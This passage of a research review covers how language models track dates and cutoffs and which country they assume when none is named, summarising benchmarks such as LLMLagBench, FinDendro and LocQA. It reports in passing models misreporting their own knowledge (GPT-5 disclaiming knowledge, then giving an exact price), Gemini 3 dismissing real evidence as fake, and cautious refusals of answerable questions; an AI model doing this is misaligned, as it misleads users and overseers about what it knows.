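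The probe built by Elbadry and colleagues has to be retrained for each new model. Its training and test facts come from the same period, ending in April 2026, and the researchers leave later dates to future work. Nobody has therefore shown that the probe can detect changes from the months after its labels end. Those changes matter most in practice, because anyone with up-to-date labels for a fact could look up the answer.

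The researchers simulated one practical use, looking up the 20 percent of questions with the highest scores. The drift probe caught 63 percent of the stale facts, compared with 49 percent for the past rate of change and 45 percent for the uncertainty of the answer's first token. Overall accuracy rose to 76.5 percent with the probe and 73.0 percent with token uncertainty, compared with 71.7 percent when the questions were chosen at random. The simulation supplied the correct answer to every question it looked up, so real search results would probably help less.

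### Why the other detector was near chance

Hossain and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. The two studies both used linear probes, overlapping relations and some of the same model families, but their detectors had to find different things.

| | Elbadry and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | The fact changed after the cutoff | The model prefers the older name until the question has a date |
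| Negative case | The fact did not change | The fact changed, but the model shows no such conflict |
| Question | Names a year | Present tense, no year |
| Models | Six instruction-tuned | Four base |
| AUROC | 0.80–0.93 | 0.47–0.66 |

The results are consistent with each other. Every fact in Hossain and colleagues' dataset had changed, so learning which posts change often would have helped little. Their detector had to find the questions on which a particular model ranks two names in the wrong order, and those questions differed greatly between models.

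Such conflicts were also rare, occurring in 2 to 7 percent of the test questions. The detector for Mistral flagged 146 of 1,337 questions, but only 16 were real conflicts, and it missed another 55. Its probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning they matched how often conflicts occurred. A detector can be well calibrated without being able to identify conflicts, for example by giving every question a 5 percent chance of conflict when 5 percent of the questions are conflicts.

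An earlier version of the test gave higher scores, 0.60 to 0.69, because questions about the same subject could appear in both the training and test data. Putting each subject in only one of the two sets lowered every model's score.

In these conflicts, the newer fact may already be in the weights, so a better detector is possible in principle. Hossain and colleagues had only 123 to 399 conflicts per model to train on, and their probe read a single layer. A detector trained on more examples, or one that reads more of the model's internal state, might do better.

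## What models know about today's date and their own cutoff

Shortly before Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version and told it that the year was 2025. The model replied that he must be tricking it. According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, he showed it articles and pictures from 2025, and it called them fakes that he had made with AI. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

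Karpathy suspected that his early version of Gemini 3 had an out-of-date system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. But the released version had the same trouble even with the correct date in its prompt. Alice Blair, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes asking it to edit a newsletter about recent AI events. Its reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. In February 2026, *Gemini's hypothetical present* reported similar reasoning with search switched on. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but only after its reasoning had described the search results as possible satire.

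These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem was. One plausible cause is that almost all of the model's training text about late 2025 was written earlier, and so consisted of plans, forecasts and stories. If so, the correct date could have made the prompt look fictional.

### Two versions of the current year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. The direct way was to ask for it, using ten different prompts. The indirect way used grammar. Given "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and given "In 2045 there", it continues with "will". The year implied by verb tense is the first year *y* for which:

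*P*(was or were | "In *y* there") < *P*(is, are or will | "In *y* there")

In 13 base models, the year the model treated as current was on average 10 months from the end of its training data. When the prompt also named a month, the average error was 9 months, but OLMo2 7B was off by five years and accounted for more than half of the total error. Without it, the average is under 5 months.

The two years come from different stages of training. By the end of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, OLMo2 1B already had an implied year of 2023, the year its training data ended. When asked directly at that point, it gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely from prompt to prompt. It answered 2023 every time only after instruction tuning, the shorter stage that teaches a model to respond to requests. Van Adrichem and colleagues then repeated the instruction tuning with 200 added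 to every year in the examples, and the model answered 2223 when asked the year, though its verbs still implied 2022.

Putting a date in the prompt has the same uneven effect. The researchers gave OLMo2 1B a system prompt stating the current year, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version they had tuned with such a line in its prompt stated the right year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tense matched that year in only 1.7 percent. The year its tense implied was always between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 years tested.

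Larger models gave mixed results:

| | Stated year matches the prompt | Verb tense matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The 1.7 percent figure therefore comes from one small model, although no model in the study did well on both measures. Most of the targets were also decades away from the training data, while a deployed model usually has to adjust by a year or two.

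The model's internal workings suggest why the date in the system prompt has so little effect on tense. In OLMo2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's state at the year's last token that controlled the verb. Replacing its value with the value from another year changed the tense. The model thus gets the tense from the year in the sentence, much as it gets a fact from its subject, without needing to compare that year with the date in the system prompt. They found no comparably stable mechanism for the year the model states when asked, and the tokens that mattered most changed with the wording of the question. Editing the weights could change either the stated year or the year implied by the model's use of tense, but changing one barely affected the other.

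It remains unclear whether the implied year affects which president or wage a model names when the question has no date. Two other tests for recovering the current year from a model's factual knowledge gave no clear results. A model may well have no single assumed current date that determines all its default answers.

### What developers supply

Several developers put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Meta does this for its Llama 3 models, as Anthropic does for Claude in its own apps. Training affects how much the date helps. The version of OLMo2 1B tuned without a line giving the date stated the right year for only 50.7 percent of targets and was off by 6.8 years on average.

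A model needs both the current date and its cutoff to judge how old its knowledge is. Without the current date, the tuned models in the study assumed a year close to the end of their training data, in effect assuming that no time had passed. In the earlier example, a model that assumed this would put the chance that the chief executive had changed at zero instead of 23 percent.

A user's location is harder to infer than the date. The latest events in the training text are a clue to the date, but the text contains no information about where a particular user is. The developer has to supply the location, for example through the location fields of OpenAI's search tool, or the user has to state it. If software fills those fields with a default location, it biases the answers toward that location without the user seeing the default.

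### Measuring a cutoff from outside

*Dated Data*, a 2024 paper by Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues, introduced an early method for estimating a model's cutoff. It tests the model on versions of the same documents from different dates and finds the date whose versions the model predicts best. They called this date the effective cutoff, and it was often much earlier than the stated one. According to *LLMLagBench*, they explained the gap by noting that recent web crawls contain a lot of old content and that deduplication software misses many near-copies. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release.

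*LLMLagBench* needs only the model's answers. Its 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025, concern news that nobody could reliably have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The benchmark then arranges the scores by date and looks for sudden drops with a change-point algorithm, which divides the sequence into segments so as to minimize:

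(total misfit between the scores and their segment's average) + (penalty × number of change points)

Each additional change point improves the fit, so without the penalty the algorithm would split the scores into far too many segments. The number of change points does not have to be chosen in advance, so the algorithm can find more than one in a model.

| | Change points | Developer's stated cutoff |
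|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | February 2023, May 2024 | August 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Its stated cutoff is therefore close to the end of its knowledge, but its scores were already lower for events in the almost two years before that. Asking the models for their cutoffs gave less accurate dates. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff.

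*LLMLagBench* suggests that partial cutoffs may reflect separate stages of training. However, the early change points of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models all fall between 19 and 26 February 2023, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. A shared source of web text could explain the timing, or the questions may become harder after that week, although Grok 4 and several other models show no drop there.

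Refusals also complicate the measurement. Models taking the benchmark are instructed to write "I don't know" when they don't know the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47 percent of questions in its middle period. A model trained to be cautious about recent events might decline some questions it could have answered.

### What models say they know

Financial researchers often test a forecasting method on past data, which is called backtesting. The test is invalid if the model learned the outcomes in training, so researchers want an accurate cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models can report which outcomes they have learned. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering share prices, Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, and monthly statistics such as inflation.

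Each fact appears in three tasks. For US inflation in June 2023, they work as follows:

- The value task asks for the figure and offers 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 percent.
- The claim task offers each figure twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing. One version asks the model to recall the figure and another asks it to predict it.
- The dated task repeats the prediction but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023.

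A model can often get such questions right by repeating the previous month's figure. The researchers therefore measured accuracy only on the numerical facts where this fails, and gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight in the Federal Reserve questions. That left 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27 percent.

| | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
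|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. More importantly, picking the right figure from four is easier than producing it. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59 percent of the time but claimed to know only 5 percent of the prices. "I do not know this value" could fairly describe a price that the model can recognize but not recall. Recognizing an outcome spoils a backtest as much as recalling it does.

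GPT-5's claims of knowledge reflected its cutoff much more accurately. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024, and it denied knowing any of the later facts. But its claims about individual facts from before the cutoff were unreliable. It denied knowing 46 percent of these facts and still got 75 percent of those right. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, continued to claim knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to near chance.

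That drop came in mid-2021, two and a half years before Llama's stated cutoff. Other methods give very different dates for closely related models:

| Method | Model | Estimated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best-predicted document versions, as repeated by van Adrichem and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
| Financial facts, Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 |
| Verb tense with a month, van Adrichem and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 |
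| News questions, *LLMLagBench* | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | October 2023 |
| Stated by Meta | Both | December 2023 |

The spread of more than four years probably comes mainly from the methods, which measure different things, rather than from differences in model size. A model can learn about a widely reported event from only a few months of text, while a monthly exchange rate appears on few pages and needs more time to accumulate mentions. For someone who asks about minimum wages, a cutoff measured on minimum wages would be more useful than any of these dates.

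### Asking a model to answer from an earlier date

Researchers who run backtests often tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. In the dated task, this instruction greatly reduced how many answers claimed prior knowledge but barely changed their accuracy. The share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 percent, while accuracy went from 76 to 75 percent. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell from 63 percent to zero and accuracy did not change. When the prompt gave the date as 31 December 2020, GPT-5's answer disclaimed any knowledge of Intel's share price for the end of January 2021, then gave the exact figure, $55.51, as a prediction.

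Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to make such instructions work better by having the model write a sentence or two before it answers. The model either restates its assigned cutoff (self-recall) or gives a relevant fact from before that cutoff, with its year (question-recall). They tested both methods on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B.

In one test, Llama was assigned a cutoff in the year of a historical event, or up to nine years earlier, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The 900 events ranged from the 13th century to the 21st, and Llama could date all of them correctly without the cutoff instruction. The right answer was always "No", which Llama gave 72.0 percent of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5 percent with self-recall followed by question-recall. A model that always said "No" would therefore have scored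 100 percent. Adding events from before the assigned cutoff would show whether the extra sentences make the model more accurate or only more likely to answer "No".

A harder test asked multiple-choice questions about outcomes that depended indirectly on later events. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Plain instruction | "Let's think step by step" | Self-recall, then question-recall |
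|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning hurts because it brings up related facts from after the cutoff. Even with the better prompts, about a third of the answers were wrong. Such prompting may be good enough for a chatbot that plays a historical character, but it is much less suitable for a backtest, where a model can word its answer as instructed and still use information from after the cutoff.

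### Models trained only on older text

The more reliable approach is to train a model only on text written no later than the chosen date. Finance researchers call this a point-in-time model. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoGPT, a family of these models that can follow instructions. Two other groups have since trained their own series, each with a model for every year from 2013 to 2024.

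Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 100 billion tokens. They selected web pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but that is fine because the aim is only to exclude later text.

Instruction tuning is a less obvious source of leaks, because modern example answers contain modern knowledge. Yan and colleagues therefore had a language model write roughly 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's documents. A program rejected any pair that contained a word that was not in its source document, except for connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns.

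Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained PIT-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year. They describe the loss of performance from excluding later text as very small, but the 2024 copy scored well below Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. On seven tests of common sense and basic science, it averaged 58.1 percent, compared with 69.2 for Gemma 3 4B, 58.5 for Gemma 3 1B (a quarter of its size) and 48.9 for ChronoGPT. The gap with Gemma 3 4B was small on everyday physical reasoning and 27 points on easy science questions. Some of it may come from Google's larger training budget rather than from the date limit.

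Yan and colleagues used their series to estimate how much knowledge of the future inflates a backtest. Their models rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When each year's headlines went to the model from the year before, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. They also fitted this equation, which leaves out the adjustments for company and date:

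return = β₁ × early rating + β₂ × (late rating − early rating)

The second term gave a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because β₂ is positive whenever the later model's rating contains useful information missing from the earlier model's. Two models with the same cutoff could produce a premium just by misinterpreting different headlines. The direct comparison, 0.330 against 0.283, is more reliable, though the later model may also be slightly better at interpreting headlines. Kelly and colleagues, who built share portfolios from their models' internal representations of news, found no such advantage for the model trained on later text.

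Point-in-time models would be a natural way to study conditional facts, because researchers would know exactly which values could have been in each model's training data. But the small ones don't appear to have learned enough for this. Qian and colleagues used their financial facts to test ChronoGPT, one DatedGPT model and an older series, TiMaGPT. Accuracy was 27 to 29 percent for dates up to each model's cutoff and 25 to 28 percent for later dates. Chance was about 27 percent, so the models showed no detectable knowledge of either period. PIT-4B, which is about three times as large, was not in the test.

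## Which country's answer a model gives when none is named

When someone asks "What is the emergency phone number?" and the software supplies no location, the model can infer the country only from the language of the question, which often leaves many possibilities. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries.

A question that doesn't name a country may have no single right answer, so most studies of such questions record which country the model's default answer fits instead of measuring accuracy.

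### LocQA

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, April 2026) introduced LocQA, a benchmark of 44 questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?". Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered each one separately for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

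The translators deliberately avoided words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset".

The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them instructions or examples. The newest, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out the answers in each reply. People checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with 92 percent of them.

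Simply counting American answers would exaggerate the bias, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be giving the local rule. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the share of matches to expect by coincidence:

*B*(US) = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. To get the expected share, they take each question, work out what fraction of the language's locales have the same answer as the United States, and average those fractions. Suppose the test consisted of three questions in French:

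| Question | US answer | French-speaking locales with the same answer | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of the alphabet | A | 7 of 7 | A |
| Telephone country code | +1 | 1 of 7 (Canada) | +33, +32 or +1 |
| National currency | US dollar | 0 of 7 | Euro |

The reply includes the US answer to two of the three questions, so the observed share is 0.67. The expected share is (1 + 1/7 + 0)/3 = 0.38, and the bias is 0.67 − 0.38 = 0.29.

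This correction works best when each reply gives a single country's answer. If the model had listed the correct code and currency for all seven French-speaking locales, its list would have included Canada's +1, and its score would still have been 0.29. The effect is larger in Spanish, because the United States is one of the 20 locales and a complete list always contains the American answer. A high score can therefore reflect a preference for the United States, a habit of giving long lists, or both.

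### How often the answer was American

Across the 11 languages other than English, the models included the US answer in an average of 50 percent of replies, compared with an expected 26 percent, for an average bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into several kinds:

| Kind | Example | Share of replies |
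|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer appears beside a correct local one | Asked in Korean for the telephone code, a model lists +82, +1 and +81 | 17.5% |
| Selection: the model picks the local answer that matches the US one | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
| Erasure: the US answer replaces the local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
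| Framing: the reply explains the local answer by contrast with the US | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, a model compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |

The remaining American answers were coincidences. Erasure is the most harmful kind, because the reader never sees a local answer, but it occurred in only about one reply in fifteen. The most common kind gives the reader the right answer along with one they don't need.

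A model can lower its US bias score by giving fewer concrete answers, so a low score is not always a good sign. In 18.2 percent of replies, the judge found neither a local answer nor the American one, and the share varied from 5 to 51 percent between models. These replies include refusals, off-topic text and sensible replies that name no specific value. Models that gave more concrete answers tended to have a higher US bias (*r* = 0.80). The ranking of the models stayed similar when the researchers left out the replies with neither answer.

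The bias was highest for questions about the state and the country (0.30) and lowest for questions about law (0.05). The law score is a poor guide to legal questions in general, because that category contains only three items, on jaywalking, paid vacation and pepper spray. Questions about the drinking age, parental leave and the minimum age for a driver's license are in the state and country category.

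### Countries that share a language

LocQA also measures which countries a model favors within one language. The regional bias for a country *c* is:

*B*(*c*) = *c*'s share of the matches in the model's replies / *c*'s share of the answers in the key

Both shares count an answer toward every country where it is correct. A value of 1 is neutral, and a value below 1 means the country's answers appear less often than they should. In Spanish, the models favored the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they overrepresented the United States and underrepresented Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

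Mor-Lan and colleagues call the models "demographic probability engines" because countries with more speakers of a language scored higher. On average, a country with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher. But the number of speakers explained only 41 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale and 14 percent on a linear one. Wealth, or the amount of text each country publishes online, may account for some of the rest.

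### Why instruction tuning increased the bias

The researchers compared base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their tuned versions to see whether instruction tuning affects these defaults. They gave both versions the same three solved examples, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would give short answers.

The tuned versions had a higher US bias in every model family, but mostly a lower regional bias. Larger models also had a higher US bias than smaller ones. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to be helpful by offering several answers, so they include small countries more often, but they also tend to add the United States as the usual extra example. The tuned models did list more answers, and this increase correlated strongly with the rise in US bias (*r* = 0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker and not statistically significant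 (*r* = 0.47, *p* = 0.15).

Part of the first correlation comes from the measure, since longer lists raise the score even when every item is correct. Languages with a single locale, such as Japanese, would make a cleaner test, because a list of correct answers for Japan should contain an American one only by coincidence.

### Public services in English and Chinese

An answer about taxes or benefits can be useless if it assumes the wrong country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) mention accountants who had to correct AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadians. In an audit published in June 2026, Wang and Suresh tested whether the language of a question affects which country's institutions a model describes.

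The study used 60 short prompts, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", with anything that pointed to a country removed. Each prompt had an English and a Chinese version. The study tested seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

Each model answered under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with a prompt to be helpful and concise, and with a prompt to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labeled all 2,520 replies by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. A second person relabeled 150 of them and chose the same label for 83 percent.

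The table combines the seven models and leaves out the "helpful" prompt, which made little difference to the overall pattern.

| Framework in the reply | English, no added prompt | English, one answer only | Chinese, no added prompt | Chinese, one answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 74.5% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53.3% |
| Another single country or region | 1% | 16% | under 1% | 1% |
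| Several countries | 46% | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |
| General principles only | 25% | 8% | 35% | 43% |

Without an instruction to give one answer, models usually handled the missing country well in English, by comparing several countries or keeping to general principles, but in Chinese they described China's system half the time. The instruction tripled the share of American answers in English but barely changed the share of replies in Chinese that described China's system. In the Chinese-developed models, that share fell from 62 to 46 percent because more of their replies became general.

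In all three conditions, all seven models used China's framework more often, and the American framework less often, when prompted in Chinese than in English. The size of the effect varied. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 gave an American answer to 25 percent of the English prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 54 percent.

Wang and Suresh do not claim that language alone causes the difference, because their audit cannot separate the effects of the training text, human feedback, the wording of the translations and hidden instructions that companies may add to their models. The Chinese prompts use the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and some use mainland legal terms. One asks about 行政复议 (administrative reconsideration), a procedure with its own statute in mainland China. A model that answers this with Chinese law may be responding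 to the term as much as to the language. Prompts in traditional characters with Taiwanese terms would help separate the two effects.

The prompts are also bare noun phrases, while real requests usually contain more clues about which country is meant. China is a reasonable guess for a question in simplified Chinese, since most people who write that way live there. But the guess can be wrong for people such as a Chinese student in Canada, who may know too little about Canadian institutions to notice the error.

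### Questions from real users

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, looked for the same problem in English questions that people had asked chatbots. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When a question gave no sign of a country, they counted a reply as a failure if it presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. A reply passed if it said clearly that the information was American.

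The failure rate was 9.13 percent without web search and 13.13 percent with it. Search may raise the rate by adding American pages to the prompt, but the difference is hard to interpret because two human annotators often disagreed about what counts as a failure. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then applied the criterion to all the replies.

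These rates are much lower than those in the other two studies, partly because many real questions have the same answer everywhere. A model has little opportunity to assume the wrong country when asked about foods high in protein, for example.

### What naming the country reveals

Naming the country helps show whether a model gives an American answer because it lacks the local fact or because it is answering for the wrong country. GPT-4o answered orange, as an American might, when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but it answered green, the usual color in Japan, when asked about pumpkins there.

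*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* calls the difference in accuracy between questions that name the country and questions that don't the explicit–implicit localization gap. The researchers measured it in seven models from 2024 or earlier. Each question had one American and one local option, such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", and the explicit version began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B.

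The explicit questions were in English and the implicit ones in the local language, so some of the gap may come from weaker language skills. This probably matters most for the largest gap, 68 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Aya model in Bengali. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap. The models had evidently learned many of the local answers and needed only a small clue to give them.

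The paper also reports that such clues take effect in the middle-to-late layers of Gemma 2 9B, roughly 23 to 30. Activation patching between questions with and without local context made the local answer more likely in these layers, whether the context came from the language or from a named country. The language had a weaker effect.

They then calculated the average change that naming a country makes to the model's internal state and added it to the model's state on questions that named none. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43 to 80 percent, compared with 100 percent when the question named the country. An average calculated only from questions about people's names also worked on other topics. This is further evidence that the model has a fairly general way of shifting its answers toward a country.

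Naming the country made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, but this drawback matters little for a question about a tax deadline.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also tested prompts that named a locale, such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?". More accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (*r* = 0.49), and the researchers conclude that the US default persists as models improve. But the number of American errors can fall even when their share rises. Suppose one model makes 40 errors in 100 answers, 10 of them American, and a better one makes 10 errors, 5 of them American. The share doubles from 25 to 50 percent, but the number halves.

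### The language of the question also affects recall

A model may recall a fact in one language but not in another. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 open models which country a city, artist, politician or landmark belongs to. They asked each of the roughly 800 questions in 13 languages and associated each language with one country, such as Saudi Arabia for Arabic.

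All 14 models made fewer errors when a question's language matched the country. Llama 3 70B, the most accurate, got 2.4 percent of the matching questions wrong and 9.9 percent of the others. For Llama 3.2 1B, the error rates were 35 and 66 percent. Some models identified the artist Rashed Al Shashai as Saudi in Arabic but not in English.

Aggarwal and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that is available to the models in only one language. But the correct answer to every matching question in Arabic was Saudi Arabia, so a model that always gave that answer in Arabic would have got them all right. The difference may therefore come partly from the same tendency to assume the language's own country. Comparing Saudi artists with artists from other Arabic-speaking countries, all in Arabic, would show how much the models recall rather than assume.

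Some of the failures were clearly problems of recall or recognition. Llama 3 70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi it confused the city with Rio de Janeiro and answered Brazil. Naming the country does not help if the model cannot connect the name in the question with what it learned in another language.

### Training a model on where its text came from

A news article's web address often shows which country it comes from when the text doesn't, but developers usually remove addresses before training. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether keeping the addresses helps a model connect facts to countries. Dhingra and colleagues had tried a similar method for dates with T5, putting the year in front of each training text.

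Researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on English-language news. For one model in each pair, every article began with its source address, country and continent. The other model was trained on the same kind of text without these labels. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of training text, 41.9 billion tokens.

The LocalNewsQA benchmark tests models with 18,700 multiple-choice questions on 17 countries. The most useful part is a set of 1,700 questions that don't name a country and have different correct answers in two of the countries. For example, the agency that publishes census figures is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and human reviewers accepted 46 of a sample of 50. Some questions still contain clues to the country, such as one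 about a kindergarten program in "a province", which points to Canada rather than the United States.

Accuracy for one country would be a misleading measure here. A model that always named the Indian agency would get every question about India right, even if it completely ignored the country in the prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore test each question under both countries and count how often the model switches its answer correctly. If *A* is the correct answer for country *a*, and *B* is the correct answer for country *b*, a paired switch requires both of these:

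score(*A* | *a*) > score(*B* | *a*)

score(*B* | *b*) > score(*A* | *b*)

The score is the average log probability per token. The model that always prefers the Indian agency meets only one of the two conditions, so it gets no credit. A stricter version of the measure also requires each correct answer to score higher than the other two options in the multiple-choice question.

The test prompts gave the country to both models in each pair, so the only intended difference between the models was whether their training text had included the labels.

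| | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Trained with labels | 7.78% | 24.13% |
| Gain | 1.74 points | 2.77 points |

The gains are small, at about 30 more correct switches out of 1,700 in the smaller model and 47 in the larger one, which still failed on three-quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues call the benefit "modest but consistent". They trained each version only once, so they cannot say how much of the difference would remain if they repeated the training.

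They also report that the gain increases with model size, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms, since the labels raised the number of switches by 29 percent in the smaller model and 13 percent in the larger one. The two models also had differently worded prompts, and only the larger model's prompt told it not to answer for a different country. Some of the large difference between the models may therefore come from the prompt.

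Some correct switches will have been accidental, because any change to a prompt can reorder two answers with similar scores. Counting the pairs that switched in the wrong direction would show how often this happened.

Ordinary models can do about as well without such labels. When the researchers put the country in the prompt, the base version of Qwen2.5 3B switched correctly on about 25 percent of the pairs, though it had been trained on far more text. Results for other models were erratic. The base version of Qwen3.5 2B scored 22 percent and the larger 4B version only 4 percent, so the measure may depend heavily on how a model handles the format of the prompt.

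A separate experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model tested which label mattered most. The web address alone gave nearly all the improvement in predicting news text, and adding the country and continent changed little. About 35 percent of the addresses had a country-code ending, such as ".lk" for Sri Lanka, and the names of news outlets may have supplied further clues. When the researchers left out a whole continent's text, the model became worse at predicting news from there, with or without labels. Labels may therefore help when a model selects the wrong country's answer, but they cannot supply a fact missing from its training text.

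### Ask, state the country, compare or infer

When the user's country is unknown, a chatbot can infer it from the language of the question, compare several countries, answer for one country and name it, or ask the user.

The easiest way to infer the country is from the question's language, and this sometimes works well, as it did for the German questions in Search Engine World's health test. Japanese and Hebrew also point strongly to one country, but Spanish does not, and English is even less informative because so many people use it as a second language. Wang and Suresh advise against relying on language alone for questions about institutions, because the people it misleads are often migrants, who may find the error hardest to notice.

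Giving answers for several countries works well when the answers are short. A reply can list the emergency numbers for Europe, North America and Britain in one line, and someone in danger should not have to answer a question first. Covering several countries works badly for tax filing or unemployment insurance, where even one country's rules take several paragraphs. The model must also choose which countries to include, and LocQA suggests that it will often include the United States and leave out Honduras.

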